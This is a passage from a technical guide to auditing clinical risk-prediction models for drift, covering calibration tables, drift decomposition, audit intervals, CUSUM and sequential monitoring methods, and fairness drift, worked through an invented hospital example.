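Suppose the hospital accepts up to nine needless checks for each useful one, so t is 10%. At launch, the 400 correct alerts minus a ninth of the 1,600 false ones are worth 222 correct alerts with no false alarms. In the concept drift quarter, the result is 200 − 1,800/9, or zero, so using the model is no better than switching it off. If the hospital accepted only six needless checks, the result would be negative. Net benefit does not detect errors that leave the decision unchanged. ADNEX underestimated risks but still had a higher net benefit than extensive surgery for every woman or for none, at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

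Accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor measure when events are rare. The invented model is 85% accurate at launch, but a model that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures in 2024 and warned against 15, including accuracy and F1. When they recalibrated ADNEX, its probabilities became more accurate, but both measures got markedly worse. They recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event.

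Publications on monitoring clinical models cover calibration less often than other measures. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 publications that described how to monitor a model in use. Twenty-seven described accuracy measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value, 11 described measures of discrimination, and only six described calibration. Few gave reasons for their choice, and only nine had tested or used a method in practice. The review's searches ended in late 2023, so practice may have improved since. In most long follow-ups, calibration worsens before other measures do, so an audit that copied its measures from this literature would probably detect the decline late.

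### Calibration by risk group

A calibration table lists predicted and observed events separately for each range of predicted risk. This is the table for the concept drift quarter.

| Risk group | Patients | Predicted events | Observed events | O/E | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2%) | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.15 |
| High (20%) | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
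| All | 12,000 | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.73 |

The overall ratio of 0.67 is far outside the launch interval of 0.92 to 1.08. The rows above it show that the model's predictions are still accurate for the 10,000 patients it does not flag but are twice the observed risk for those it does. An auditor who saw only the overall ratio might have cut every prediction by a third, which would have made the model understate the risk of most patients in the hospital.

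The table also shows errors that cancel out overall, as when the observed rate falls to 15% in the high-risk group and rises to 3% in the low-risk group. Of the three summary figures, only the slope changes, to 0.70. The table shows the observed-to-predicted ratios behind that change, 0.75 in the high-risk group and 1.50 in the low-risk group.

Real models produce a range of scores, and auditors usually sort patients into ten groups of equal size, some of which may have too few events for a precise estimate. If the lowest-risk group at the invented hospital had 1,200 patients with a risk of 0.5%, it would have about six events, and the interval around a ratio of 1 would run from 0.45 to 2.2. Fewer groups, with boundaries near the alert threshold, are often more useful. Auditors can also avoid grouping by plotting a smoothed calibration curve with a confidence band.

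A single-number summary of such a table can hide errors. The expected calibration error averages the gap between predicted and observed risk over all patients. In the concept drift quarter it is only 1.7 percentage points, because five in six patients are in the group with no error. Van Calster and colleagues consider the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a traditional significance test for calibration, outdated. It misses serious errors when there are few patients and flags trivial ones when there are many.

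Control charts and audit schedules determine how far a measure must fall before chance is an unlikely explanation. The hospital decides separately how large a fall would worry it. Dolin and colleagues propose that the hospital set this tolerance beforehand and test whether the fall exceeds it, instead of testing for any fall at all.

### Checking for faults first

A data fault can look like a change in patients' risk. In the quarter when laboratory results arrived late, the model gave 500 high-risk patients a score of 2%. The calibration table would show 300 events against 210 predicted among patients with low scores, an O/E ratio of 1.43, and a ratio of 1.00 among those with high scores. An auditor could conclude that low-risk patients had become sicker. Running the model again with the complete results would give a ratio of 1 in both groups, suggesting that the laboratory feed was at fault.

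The auditor starts with the checks that need no outcomes: missing and late inputs, the model version, and the fixed reference set. The auditor also checks the outcome definition by applying the current version to launch-quarter patients. If this gives a different number of events than was counted at launch, some of the apparent drift comes from the labels.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, used a statistical test called SHIFT to find a fault in data extraction. They took a model that predicted unplanned readmissions at an academic hospital and applied it to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as a likely explanation for both data drift and concept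 drift. This led them to suspect that the variable meant different things at the two hospitals, and they found that the hospitals extracted it differently. After they corrected the extraction, data drift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

### How much does the case mix explain?

Suppose the neighbouring hospital closes and the new treatment protocol starts in the same quarter. The invented hospital now has 4,000 high-risk patients, of whom 10% deteriorate, and 8,000 low-risk patients, of whom 2% deteriorate. To separate the effects of the two changes, the auditor reweights the launch data to match the new mix of patients. The high-risk share has doubled, so each high-risk launch patient counts as two. The low-risk share has fallen from 83.3% to 66.7%, so each low-risk launch patient counts as 0.8. The reweighted data give an estimate of how the model would have performed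 if only the patient mix had changed.

| | Launch | Launch, reweighted to the new mix | New quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients classified wrongly | 15.0% | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Net benefit, as correct alerts per quarter | 222 | 444 | 0 |

The change from the first column to the second is the effect of data drift, and the change from the second to the third is the effect of concept drift. The size of each effect depends on the measure. The case mix explains 13 points (80%) of the 16.3-point rise in wrong classifications, but none of the fall in the O/E ratio. By net benefit, the sicker patients would have doubled the model's value, but the change in outcomes eliminated all of it. Saying that "80% of the decline is due to data drift" is therefore close to meaningless without naming the measure, and here it would steer the hospital away from the real problem,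 concept drift.

Reweighting works only for kinds of patients the hospital already treated at launch. If the hospital later opens a maternity unit, there are no maternity patients from launch to weight more heavily. If there were ten, each would represent many current patients, and one or two events among them would determine the result.

Sometimes the average prediction is enough to rule out case mix. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and in their 2023 article Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The formula was fixed, so the average prediction could rise only because the recorded inputs had become riskier. Sicker patients should have raised mortality, yet it fell. Either surgery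 had improved considerably, or hospitals had begun to record risk factors more thoroughly, which raises predictions even when patients are no sicker. Either change would lower mortality among patients with the same recorded inputs.

### Has the risk changed for patients with the same score?

The calibration table already gives a rough answer. For a formal test, the auditor pools launch and recent patients and fits

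ln(odds of the event) = a + b × L + c × T + d × T × L

where L is the logarithm of the predicted odds and T is 0 for launch patients and 1 for recent ones. If c and d are both zero, patients with a given score fare as they did at launch, however many of them there now are. In the concept drift quarter, c is −1.26 and d is −0.32. In the bad winter, when label shift doubled the number of events, c is 0.75 and d is exactly zero, because label shift multiplies the odds by the same factor at every score. A changed intercept with an unchanged slope is thus a sign that the outcome has become more or less common across the board.

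A test cannot distinguish concept drift from data drift unless it holds the score or the inputs constant. The concept drift test that Dolin and colleagues describe compares the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes between two periods, assuming that the distribution of inputs has not changed. After pure data drift that assumption is false, and the test would falsely indicate concept drift.

### Does a refitted model do better?

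The auditor can also refit the model on recent data and compare it with the old model, and with adjusted versions of the old model, on recent patients whose data were not used to fit any of them. If adjusting the intercept works as well as a full refit, only the general level of risk has changed. If the full refit is clearly better than any adjustment of the old scores, the weights of individual inputs have changed.

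In the concept drift quarter, a refitted model would predict 2% and 10%. Its Brier score would be 0.031 instead of the old model's 0.033, but its AUROC would still be 0.67 because both models rank the patients identically. The AUROC fell from 0.76 because these inputs no longer separate the patients as well, and no refit on the same inputs could restore it.

Changed coefficients alone are weak evidence that a model has failed. The review by Andersen and colleagues includes a proposal to refit the model repeatedly and compare how far its coefficients have moved with the variation among 100 models fitted to random parts of the original data. This tests whether the coefficients have moved by more than chance, but the changes may offset one another in the model's predictions. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care patients in Silesia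 from 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between earlier and later years. Yet a model tested on a later period ranked patients as well as before and had a calibration slope near 1, and only the intercept moved. The study calls this "level drift" and distinguishes it from "structural drift", in which the old weights no longer work.

A model refitted on too little data can also perform worse than the old one for reasons unrelated to drift. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* simulated a simultaneous shift in case mix, event rate and the effect of one predictor. A model built only on data from the new population had the lowest AUROC, 0.77, and a median calibration slope of 0.73. Updating only the intercept of models built on related data gave slopes of about 0.75, while updating the intercept and slope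 together gave a median between 0.95 and 1.00. Results varied much more between simulated datasets when both were updated, so a hospital that does this once could get a result well below the median.

### Published methods for splitting a fall in performance

With dozens of inputs, the auditor cannot calculate the weights by hand. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) derives them from a domain classifier, which auditors also use to detect data drift. If the two sets are equally large, each old patient's weight is the probability that the classifier gives to "new", and each new patient's weight is the probability it gives to "old". Both weighted sets then represent the same population, mainly patients who are common in both periods. Because the auditor compares outcomes only within this population, there is no need to guess how the model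 would have performed in the old period on kinds of patients it had not seen then.

The method splits the rise in errors into three parts. For the quarter when both changes happened at the invented hospital, 23% of the shared population is high-risk, compared with 17% of the old population and 33% of the new one. The model misclassifies 20.0% of the shared population under the old outcomes and 22.3% under the new ones.

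| Step | Wrongly classified | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old patients to shared patients, old outcomes | 15.0% → 20.0% | +5.0 | Data drift |
| Old outcomes to new outcomes, shared patients | 20.0% → 22.3% | +2.3 | Concept drift |
| Shared patients to new patients, new outcomes | 22.3% → 31.3% | +9.0 | Data drift |

Simple reweighting attributed 3.3 points to concept drift, and this method attributes 2.3. Both figures are valid, and they differ because the harm from concept drift falls on high-risk patients, and the shared population has fewer of them than the new one.

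Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, handle the same ambiguity by averaging over every order in which the changes could have happened. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Concept drift adds 3.3 points to the fall if the case mix changes first and 1.7 if concept drift comes first, so its Shapley value is 2.5 points. The case mix's is 13.8. The method can also divide the fall among many separate causes, such as age and vital signs given age, but the auditor has to supply a diagram of which variables influence which.

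The researchers tried the method on a model that predicted death in intensive care, trained at four hospitals in the US Midwest and tested at four in the South. They had deliberately removed older patients from the Midwest data to create a shift. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to differences in age. Adding older patients to the training data then removed 36.6% of the gap. The test shows that the method can recover a known cause with only 250 patients from the new site.

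Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, give confidence intervals for each part, and their clinical example had no artificial shift. At a large safety-net hospital, a readmission model trained on the general patient population had an accuracy of 70%, but only 53% among patients with heart failure. Most of the fall came from data drift. Comparing averages did not reveal the source, since nearly every variable differed significantly. The decomposition singled out two diagnosis groups, drug-induced or toxic conditions and mental or substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The intervals were too wide to establish which group contributed more.

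These methods look useful, but there is little evidence for them in audits. The clinical examples compare hospitals or patient groups, whereas an audit compares two periods at one hospital, where the changes are usually smaller. The two readmission examples explain a fall in accuracy, a measure that counts a missed patient and a false alarm as equal errors. Sample size also limits what the methods can detect. In simulations with 8,000 records from each setting, Singh and colleagues' method detected an outcome change confined to one subgroup in 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for the alternatives they tested.

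### Variables that nobody recorded

Whether a change looks like data drift or concept drift depends on which variables the auditor has. Suppose that at launch, half of the invented hospital's 2,000 high-risk patients live in nursing homes. Of these, 30% deteriorate, compared with 10% of the others. The model does not use residence and correctly predicts an average risk of 20%. Then the nursing homes start treating their residents on site, and patients who live at home fill the hospital beds. All 2,000 high-risk patients now have a 10% risk. The calibration table is identical to the one for the new treatment protocol, with ratios of 1.00 and 0.50, and every test described above would indicate concept drift, even though only the mix of patients has changed.

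That is correct by the strict definition, because patients with the same inputs now have a different risk. But no individual's risk has changed, and an auditor who looked for a new treatment would not find one. If the audit set included residence, reweighting would give launch patients from nursing homes a weight of zero and the others a weight of two. The launch data would then have a high-risk rate of 10%, and the change in case mix would explain the whole fall.

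Cai and colleagues showed this with census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education, and then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and their method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes the general case, in which a shift in a variable that influences both inputs and outcome changes the associations in the data while the underlying causes work as before. Feng and colleagues add that measurement error and a different outcome definition can also show up as a change in outcomes.

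An audit generally cannot determine from records alone why a model's performance fell, even with more records of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues construct two cases in which performance falls by exactly the same amount, but for different reasons. In one, the inputs cause the outcome and the inputs have shifted. In the other, the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and the outcome has become more common.

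An audit set should therefore include admission source, residence, ward, treating team and the dates of new protocols as well as the model's inputs. These take little work to add, and an auditor can reweight or split the data by any of them. Staff may know other relevant details that the data don't record. Guan and colleagues describe a pneumonia risk model that failed when a new hospital adopted it. The analysts traced the failure to a difference in the two hospitals' policies on whom to admit to intensive care.

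## How often should audits run, and when is a change more than chance?

An audit needs enough events to distinguish a real change from chance, and those take time to collect. Frequent audits can find a failing model sooner, but each one covers fewer patients, and every extra test adds to the risk of a false alarm. A hospital therefore has to choose its audit interval and its rule for raising an alarm together.

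### What determines the interval

If a change starts on the first day of an audit period and the audit at the end of that period finds it, then

detection delay = audit interval + label lag + analysis time

The hypothetical hospital waits up to 30 days for outcomes. If the analysis takes another two weeks, the delay is 135 days with quarterly audits and 74 days with monthly ones. Weekly audits would only cut it to 51 days, because 44 days of waiting and analysis remain regardless of how often the hospital audits.

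A delay matters more when a failing model does more harm. In the quarter when laboratory results arrived late, the model missed 100 more deteriorations than usual, or about eight a week. If nobody noticed the missing results, a delay of 135 days would mean about 150 extra missed patients, and a delay of 74 days about 80. A model that only sorts routine follow-up calls can safely be audited less often.

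An audit that covers more events can detect smaller changes. In a quarter, the hospital expects 600 events, with a standard deviation of about √(600 × 0.95), or 24. If the model is right, 95% of quarters will have between 553 and 647 events. If the true event rate is 10% below prediction, the quarterly count will average 540 and fall below 553 about 70% of the time. In a month, the hospital expects 200 events, and the 95% range is 173 to 227. With the same 10% fall, the monthly count will average 180 and fall below 173 only about 30% of the time.

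| Audit interval | Expected events | Chance of detecting a 10% fall | Chance of detecting a fall of a third | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 46 | 10% | 67% | 51 days |
| Month | 200 | 30% | over 99% | 74 days |
| Quarter | 600 | 70% | over 99% | 135 days |
| Year | 2,400 | over 99% | over 99% | 409 days |

For a small change, the delay can be longer than the formula gives. If events fall by 10% halfway through a quarter, only half of that quarter's patients are affected. The audit then has about a one in four chance of finding the change, so the hospital will probably have to wait for the next one.

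An earlier outcome can shorten the label lag. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest checking how well a model for 30-day survival predicts survival to five days, as an early warning. If half of the invented hospital's events happened within five days of admission, an audit of those events could start 25 days sooner. But it would have only 300 expected events, which would lower its chance of detecting a 10% fall from about 70% to about 40%.

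The interval also depends on how fast a model's performance changes. Kopanitsa's four systems lost calibration within three months of launch, whereas the US veterans' risk score showed no significant change in two years, so it seems sensible to audit more often in a model's first year. In an epidemic, audits on fixed dates may come too late. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes COVID-19 models in New York City whose developers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, and did so again after every 500 more. At the invented hospital, 500 patients would arrive in about four days. A window of 2,000 would contain about 100 events, so an O/E ratio between 0.83 and 1.21 could be due to chance.

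Reviewers' time is often the main limit on how often audits can run. If a clinician needs 15 minutes per chart, reviewing 300 charts takes 75 hours, or 300 hours a year for quarterly audits and 900 for monthly ones. Events the hospital already records, such as deaths and transfers, take little time to count, so it can check those every month and review charts quarterly or yearly.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

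A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one audit out of 20 on average. If a hospital audits a stable model every quarter for five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Testing several measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. At the 5% significance level, a hospital that tests five unrelated measures every quarter has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, adds that someone who checks calibration every day at this level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year.

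The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of planned tests. With 20 audits, each would use a level of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm in five years would be about 5%. But the chance that a quarterly audit detects a 10% fall would drop from about 70% to about 30%.

Some apparent false alarms have a real cause unrelated to the model's age. Flu raises the number of events every winter, so a test that compares winter with the launch quarter will detect the rise every year. Feng and colleagues' 2022 article suggests accounting for the season when estimating the expected value, then monitoring the difference between the expected and observed values.

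### Control limits and the CUSUM chart

Factories have used control charts to handle repeated checks for about a century. Each chart plots a measure over time between two limits, and a point outside the limits raises an alarm. Quality engineers call the ordinary variation inside the limits "common-cause" variation and an unexpected change in the system "special-cause" variation.

A Shewhart chart, the oldest type, usually puts the limits three standard deviations from the expected value. For the invented hospital's quarterly count, the limits are 528 and 672 events. A stable model's count would cross them by chance about once in 370 audits, or once in 93 years. The chart would certainly catch the concept drift quarter, with its 400 events. But it would detect a 10% fall in only about 30% of quarters, because it tests each quarter's count separately, so a run of slightly low counts doesn't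 trigger it.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the shortfalls. After each period, the auditor calculates

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + expected events − observed events − K)

and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, H. K is usually half the smallest change that the hospital wants to detect quickly. To find a 10% fall in monthly data, which is 20 events, K is 10. Suppose H is 30 and the hospital sees 188, 179, 176 and 182 events in four successive months. The sum goes to 2, 13, 27 and 35, and the chart raises an alarm in the fourth month. None of these counts is below 173, so four separate monthly tests would have found nothing. A second chart, with observed and expected events swapped, detects a rise.

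The choice of rule determines how often false alarms occur and how long a real change goes unnoticed. The averages below are approximate, apply to the invented hospital, and exclude the 44 days of label lag and analysis.

| Rule | Time to a false alarm | Time to detect a 10% fall | Time to detect a fall of a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly test at the 5% level | 20 months | 3 months | 1 month |
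| Quarterly test at the 5% level | 5 years | 4 months | 3 months |
| Monthly, limits at three standard deviations | 31 years | 20 months | 1 month |
| Quarterly, limits at three standard deviations | 93 years | 10 months | 3 months |
| Monthly CUSUM (K = 10, H = 30) | 5 years | 4 months | 1 month |

The monthly CUSUM raises false alarms about as rarely as the quarterly test and detects the small fall about as fast, but it detects the large fall two months sooner. It is the best choice in the table for a hospital that can easily obtain outcome labels.

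*KAISEN* (2026) presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models and shows the same trade-off on models for 16 diseases. In each of 48 runs, the researchers introduced a shift halfway through 40 successive windows of data.

| CUSUM limit (standard deviations) | Shifts detected | Median delay | Windows per false alarm | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 windows | 10 | 11 of 48 |
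| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 window | 21 | 5 of 48 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 windows | 52 | 3 of 48 |

Doubling the limit cut the false alarms from 59 to 11 and lost only three detections. The 59 false alarms came from 11 runs, probably because a sum that has crossed its limit tends to stay above it. A hospital would investigate each cluster of alarms once, so the lowest limit would lead to fewer investigations than its rate of one false alarm in ten windows suggests.

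A monthly total can hide opposite errors in two risk groups. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, designed a CUSUM that uses each prediction and its outcome instead. The auditor first specifies a kind of miscalibration that would matter, using two numbers, δ and γ:

adjusted risk = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

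Here p is the model's prediction, δ multiplies the odds, and γ stretches or compresses the predictions. If δ is 0.5 and γ is 1, the odds are half what the model predicts, and a 20% risk becomes 11%. For each patient, the chart adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the observed outcome under the adjusted risk divided by its probability under the model. In the invented hospital, a flagged patient who stays well adds ln(0.889/0.8), or 0.105, and one who deteriorates subtracts 0.588. While 20% of flagged patients deteriorate, the average contribution is −0.033, and the sum keeps returning to zero. After the new treatment protocol cuts the rate to 10%, the average rises to +0.036, and the sum climbs.

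Franck and colleagues set the chart's alarm limit by simulation. At each step, they generated 5,000 sets of outcomes as if the model were right, and chose a limit that 0.5% of the sets exceeded. With a calibrated model, the chart took 205 to 234 steps on average to raise a false alarm. When they doubled or halved the odds, or the spread of the log-odds, it raised an alarm after 14 to 43 steps on average. Each step had between one and about four predictions.

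Detection would probably be slower than this in a hospital, because the simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which made each outcome more informative than that of a ward patient with a 2% risk. The chart does suit commercial products, because it requires only predictions and outcomes, not knowledge of how the model works.

### Adaptive windowing

Unlike a CUSUM, adaptive windowing (Adwin), a 2007 method by Bifet and Gavaldà, doesn't need a reference value or a smallest change worth detecting. It keeps a window of recent values and tries different points at which to split it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while nothing changes, which makes small changes easier to find, and shrinks after a change.

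To monitor calibration error, an auditor can use each patient's outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk, which averages zero when the model is calibrated. One version of the threshold is

√(2vL/m) + 2L/(3m), with L = ln(2n/d) and 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

where n is the number of values in the window, n_old and n_new are the numbers in its two parts, v is their variance and d is the accepted false-alarm rate. Suppose the window holds 2,000 flagged patients from before the new treatment protocol and d is 0.05. The average error among later flagged patients is −0.10. The threshold drops below 0.10 after about 630 of them, which is four weeks' worth. Most unflagged patients would only dilute the signal, so it helps to run Adwin separately for each risk group.

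After an alarm, the remaining window consists mostly of patients treated since the change, which gives the auditor an approximate start date to investigate. Farran points out, however, that Adwin limits the chance of a false alarm within one window but not over the whole life of a model, during which the number of comparisons keeps growing.

### Tests that remain valid under continual looking

In Farran's alternative, the auditor bets against the model. If a gambler starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, the chance that she ever has £20 is at most 5%, however long she plays. For each flagged patient at the invented hospital, the auditor multiplies the stake by the ratio from Franck and colleagues' chart, which is 1.11 if the patient stays well and 0.56 if the patient deteriorates. These bets are fair as long as the model is right. The auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 times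 its starting value, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, whether the hospital checks once a year or after every patient.

If the betting started on the day of the new protocol, the alarm would come after about 83 flagged patients, or less than four days. But nobody knows that day in advance, and a stake bet against a sound model for a year would have shrunk to almost nothing. Farran therefore divides the initial stake among all possible starting points, with a share of 1/(t(t + 1)) for the bet that starts with the t-th patient. Later bets get smaller shares, so the method needs more evidence the longer a model has been stable. After a year, when t is about 8,000, the new bet has to grow 1.3 billion-fold to raise the alarm, which takes about 580 flagged patients, or nearly four weeks.

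PITMonitor, Farran's full method, lets the auditor test for miscalibration without specifying its type. It records where each outcome fell within the predicted distribution and ranks that position among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method learns which ranks have become more common and bets on them.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 stable observations followed by 2,500 after a change. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected an abrupt change after 77 observations on average. Adwin raised a false alarm in 0.9% and needed only 27 observations. When the change began in a small part of the data and spread, PITMonitor took 1,919 observations and Adwin 115. In this test, Adwin raised fewer false alarms and detected changes sooner, although it lacks PITMonitor's lifelong guarantee. That guarantee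 would matter only over much longer periods. The Page-Hinkley test, a CUSUM under another name, raised false alarms in 99.6% of the stable streams. Farran ran it with the software's default settings, so the result is more a warning about those settings than about the CUSUM.

None of these streams came from patients. PITMonitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves, and its guarantee assumes that a stable model's results do not vary over time. Flu seasons would violate that assumption.

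### Should monitoring be a series of hypothesis tests?

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as a set of formal hypothesis tests with stated rates of false alarms and missed changes. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If so, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ, and then looks for the patients most affected. This order works only if the first test includes outcomes, because inputs alone do not reveal concept drift.

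They reject three alternatives. A model that updates itself continually needs frequent labels and keeps changing while auditors assess it. Bayesian change-point detection, which estimates the probability that a change has occurred, depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods, including the ranks in PITMonitor, assume that the order of patients carries no information, but seasons and treatment changes violate this assumption.

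The case for stating error rates is strong, because without them a hospital cannot know whether a year with no detected change means that the model is sound or that the audits were too small to find a problem. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that scarce labels limit their tests, that complex data reduce the chance of detecting a change, and that they assume patients within each period are independent.

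A tolerance makes small samples a bigger problem. If the invented hospital tolerates a 10% fall in events and tests at the 5% level for anything worse, it will raise an alarm only when there are fewer than 503 events, an O/E ratio of 0.84. It would miss a true fall of 15% in more than 60% of quarters. Failing to find a large fall does not demonstrate that there was none, although Dolin and colleagues say that this test is particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance. To demonstrate that, the hospital would have to reverse the test and show that any fall is smaller than 10%, which takes at least 578 events. A perfectly calibrated model would pass the reversed test in about 83% of quarters, but in only about 20% at a small hospital with 50 expected events.

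Dolin and colleagues also class control charts as heuristics without formal guarantees, which seems too strict. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) defines a control chart as a sequential hypothesis test, and the limits that Franck and colleagues simulate have a stated false-alarm rate. Dolin and colleagues' basic test compares two fixed samples, so a hospital that repeated it every quarter without correction would run into the 64% problem. They mention methods for repeated testing as an addition.

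Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that AUROC is easy to interpret but slow to reveal a change. A test for overconfident predictions in any group of patients can detect a change sooner, but a positive result may come from a very small group, or from a model that was poorly calibrated to begin with. A hospital may reasonably prefer AUROC if its clinicians have to act on the result.

### Calendars, triggers and continuous monitoring

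A fixed audit schedule is easy to plan and does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. Some developers also update their models on a fixed schedule. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that the developers of QRISK, a cardiovascular risk model, now update it yearly. But a fixed schedule does not respond to events. If the invented hospital replaced its laboratory system the day after a quarter began, no scheduled audit would report on the change for more than four months.

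Many changes, such as a new scanner, a record-system upgrade, a revised treatment guideline or a vendor's new release, have a known date. In *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) recommend that a team of clinicians and technical staff watch for such changes and work out which models each one affects. The team can then, for example, remap a model's inputs before an upgrade. This requires a list of every model's inputs and their sources, and constant attention from skilled people.

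An event-triggered audit also has a statistical advantage because the date of the possible change is known. The auditor can plan a single comparison of patients before and after that date rather than search for when a change occurred. At the invented hospital, the first month after an upgrade would provide about 200 expected events, enough to detect a fall of a third almost every time. Running the fixed reference set through the model on the day of the upgrade would reveal some faults immediately.

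Triggers miss gradual or unannounced changes. Users often notice these and complain, as the nurses at Michigan did about the sepsis alerts. Davis and colleagues say that hospitals have long relied on such complaints by default, but they consider this a last resort, because by then patients may have been harmed and clinicians may have lost trust in the model. A complaint is still a good reason for an extra audit.

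Continuous monitoring detects changes in inputs and alert numbers fastest, but it too must wait for outcome labels to measure accuracy. Its automatic alarms can also respond to clinically trivial changes, as Davis and colleagues warn. The approaches work best together. The invented hospital could count missing inputs and alerts every day, update a CUSUM each month as labels arrive, and run a full audit each quarter that covers subgroups and a sample of charts. It would also run an audit after any planned change, alarm or credible complaint. After a deliberate change, such as a new model version, the auditor should calculate new control limits, since the old ones describe the previous model.

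### Alarm limits and retraining thresholds

An alarm limit depends on how much a measure varies by chance and how many false alarms the hospital has the capacity to investigate. A retraining threshold depends on how much harm the model's errors do and on the risk that a new model would be worse. The invented hospital's alarm limits for its quarterly O/E ratio might be 0.92 and 1.08, while the retraining threshold could be much further from 1. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* advises considering the number of patients, the event rate and the available resources when choosing how and how often to update a model.

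Feng and colleagues' 2022 article recommends that a team investigate the root cause of an alarm before deciding whether to correct anything. The team can draw a fishbone diagram, a standard tool in hospital quality work, with the fall in performance at the head and possible causes on the branches. In the quarter with late laboratory results, the O/E ratio was 1.18, well outside the alarm limits, but the model was sound. Retraining it on that quarter's data before investigating would have made it associate missing results with sicker patients, and its predictions would have become wrong once somebody repaired the laboratory feed.

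Small hospitals can have the opposite problem. Their alarm limits may be so wide that an O/E ratio triggers no alarm even though it would call for retraining if it were not due to chance. The absence of an alarm is then not evidence that the model is sound, and the hospital should collect more outcomes before the next scheduled audit.

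## How can an audit find a bias that was absent at launch?

A model can keep its average performance while getting worse for some patients. An auditor can find this fairness drift by calculating the usual performance measures separately for each patient group and comparing the gaps between groups with those at launch. Small groups have few events, so a real gap is easy to miss. Two measures of the same gap can also move in opposite directions.

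### How a gap opens

A new device may work less well for one group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are a well-known example. *KAISEN* cites Sjoding and colleagues, who found that Black patients had dangerously low oxygen despite an acceptable reading three times as often as White patients. Suppose 600 of the invented hospital's 12,000 patients have dark skin, and the hospital buys oximeters that read too high for them. At launch, 100 of the 600 were high-risk, and 30 of the 600 deteriorated, 20 of whom had been flagged. The false readings now make half of the 100 look safe, and the model gives those patients a risk of 2%. In this group, sensitivity falls from 67% to 33% and the O/E ratio rises from 1.00 to 1.43. Across the hospital, sensitivity is still 65% and the ratio is 1.02, so an audit of all patients together would find nothing wrong.

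Equipment can also differ between sites. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a change of mammography machine doubled an AI reader's recall rate. If a screening service replaced the machine at only one clinic, the extra recalls would all be among women who live nearby.

An illness may become more common in only one group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that gaps between groups in sensitivity and specificity stay the same if the group's patients with the outcome look as they did before, and so do those without it. Gaps in positive predictive value and in the share of patients flagged generally change. If the event rate among the 600 patients doubled in this way, the group's results would change as the whole hospital's did in the bad winter. An auditor who compared only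 sensitivity would find no gap, although the model would predict little more than half as many events as the group had.

Updating the model for the average patient can also introduce a bias. Suppose the new treatment protocol halves the risk of high-risk patients, but staff do not offer it to 600 people because nobody has translated the consent form. Of the 2,000 flagged patients, the 1,900 who were offered the treatment now have a 10% risk, and the 100 who were not still have a 20% risk. If the hospital recalibrates the model on all patients, it will predict a 10.5% risk for every flagged patient. That is nearly right for the 1,900 but about half the true risk for the 100, whose predictions were correct before the update.

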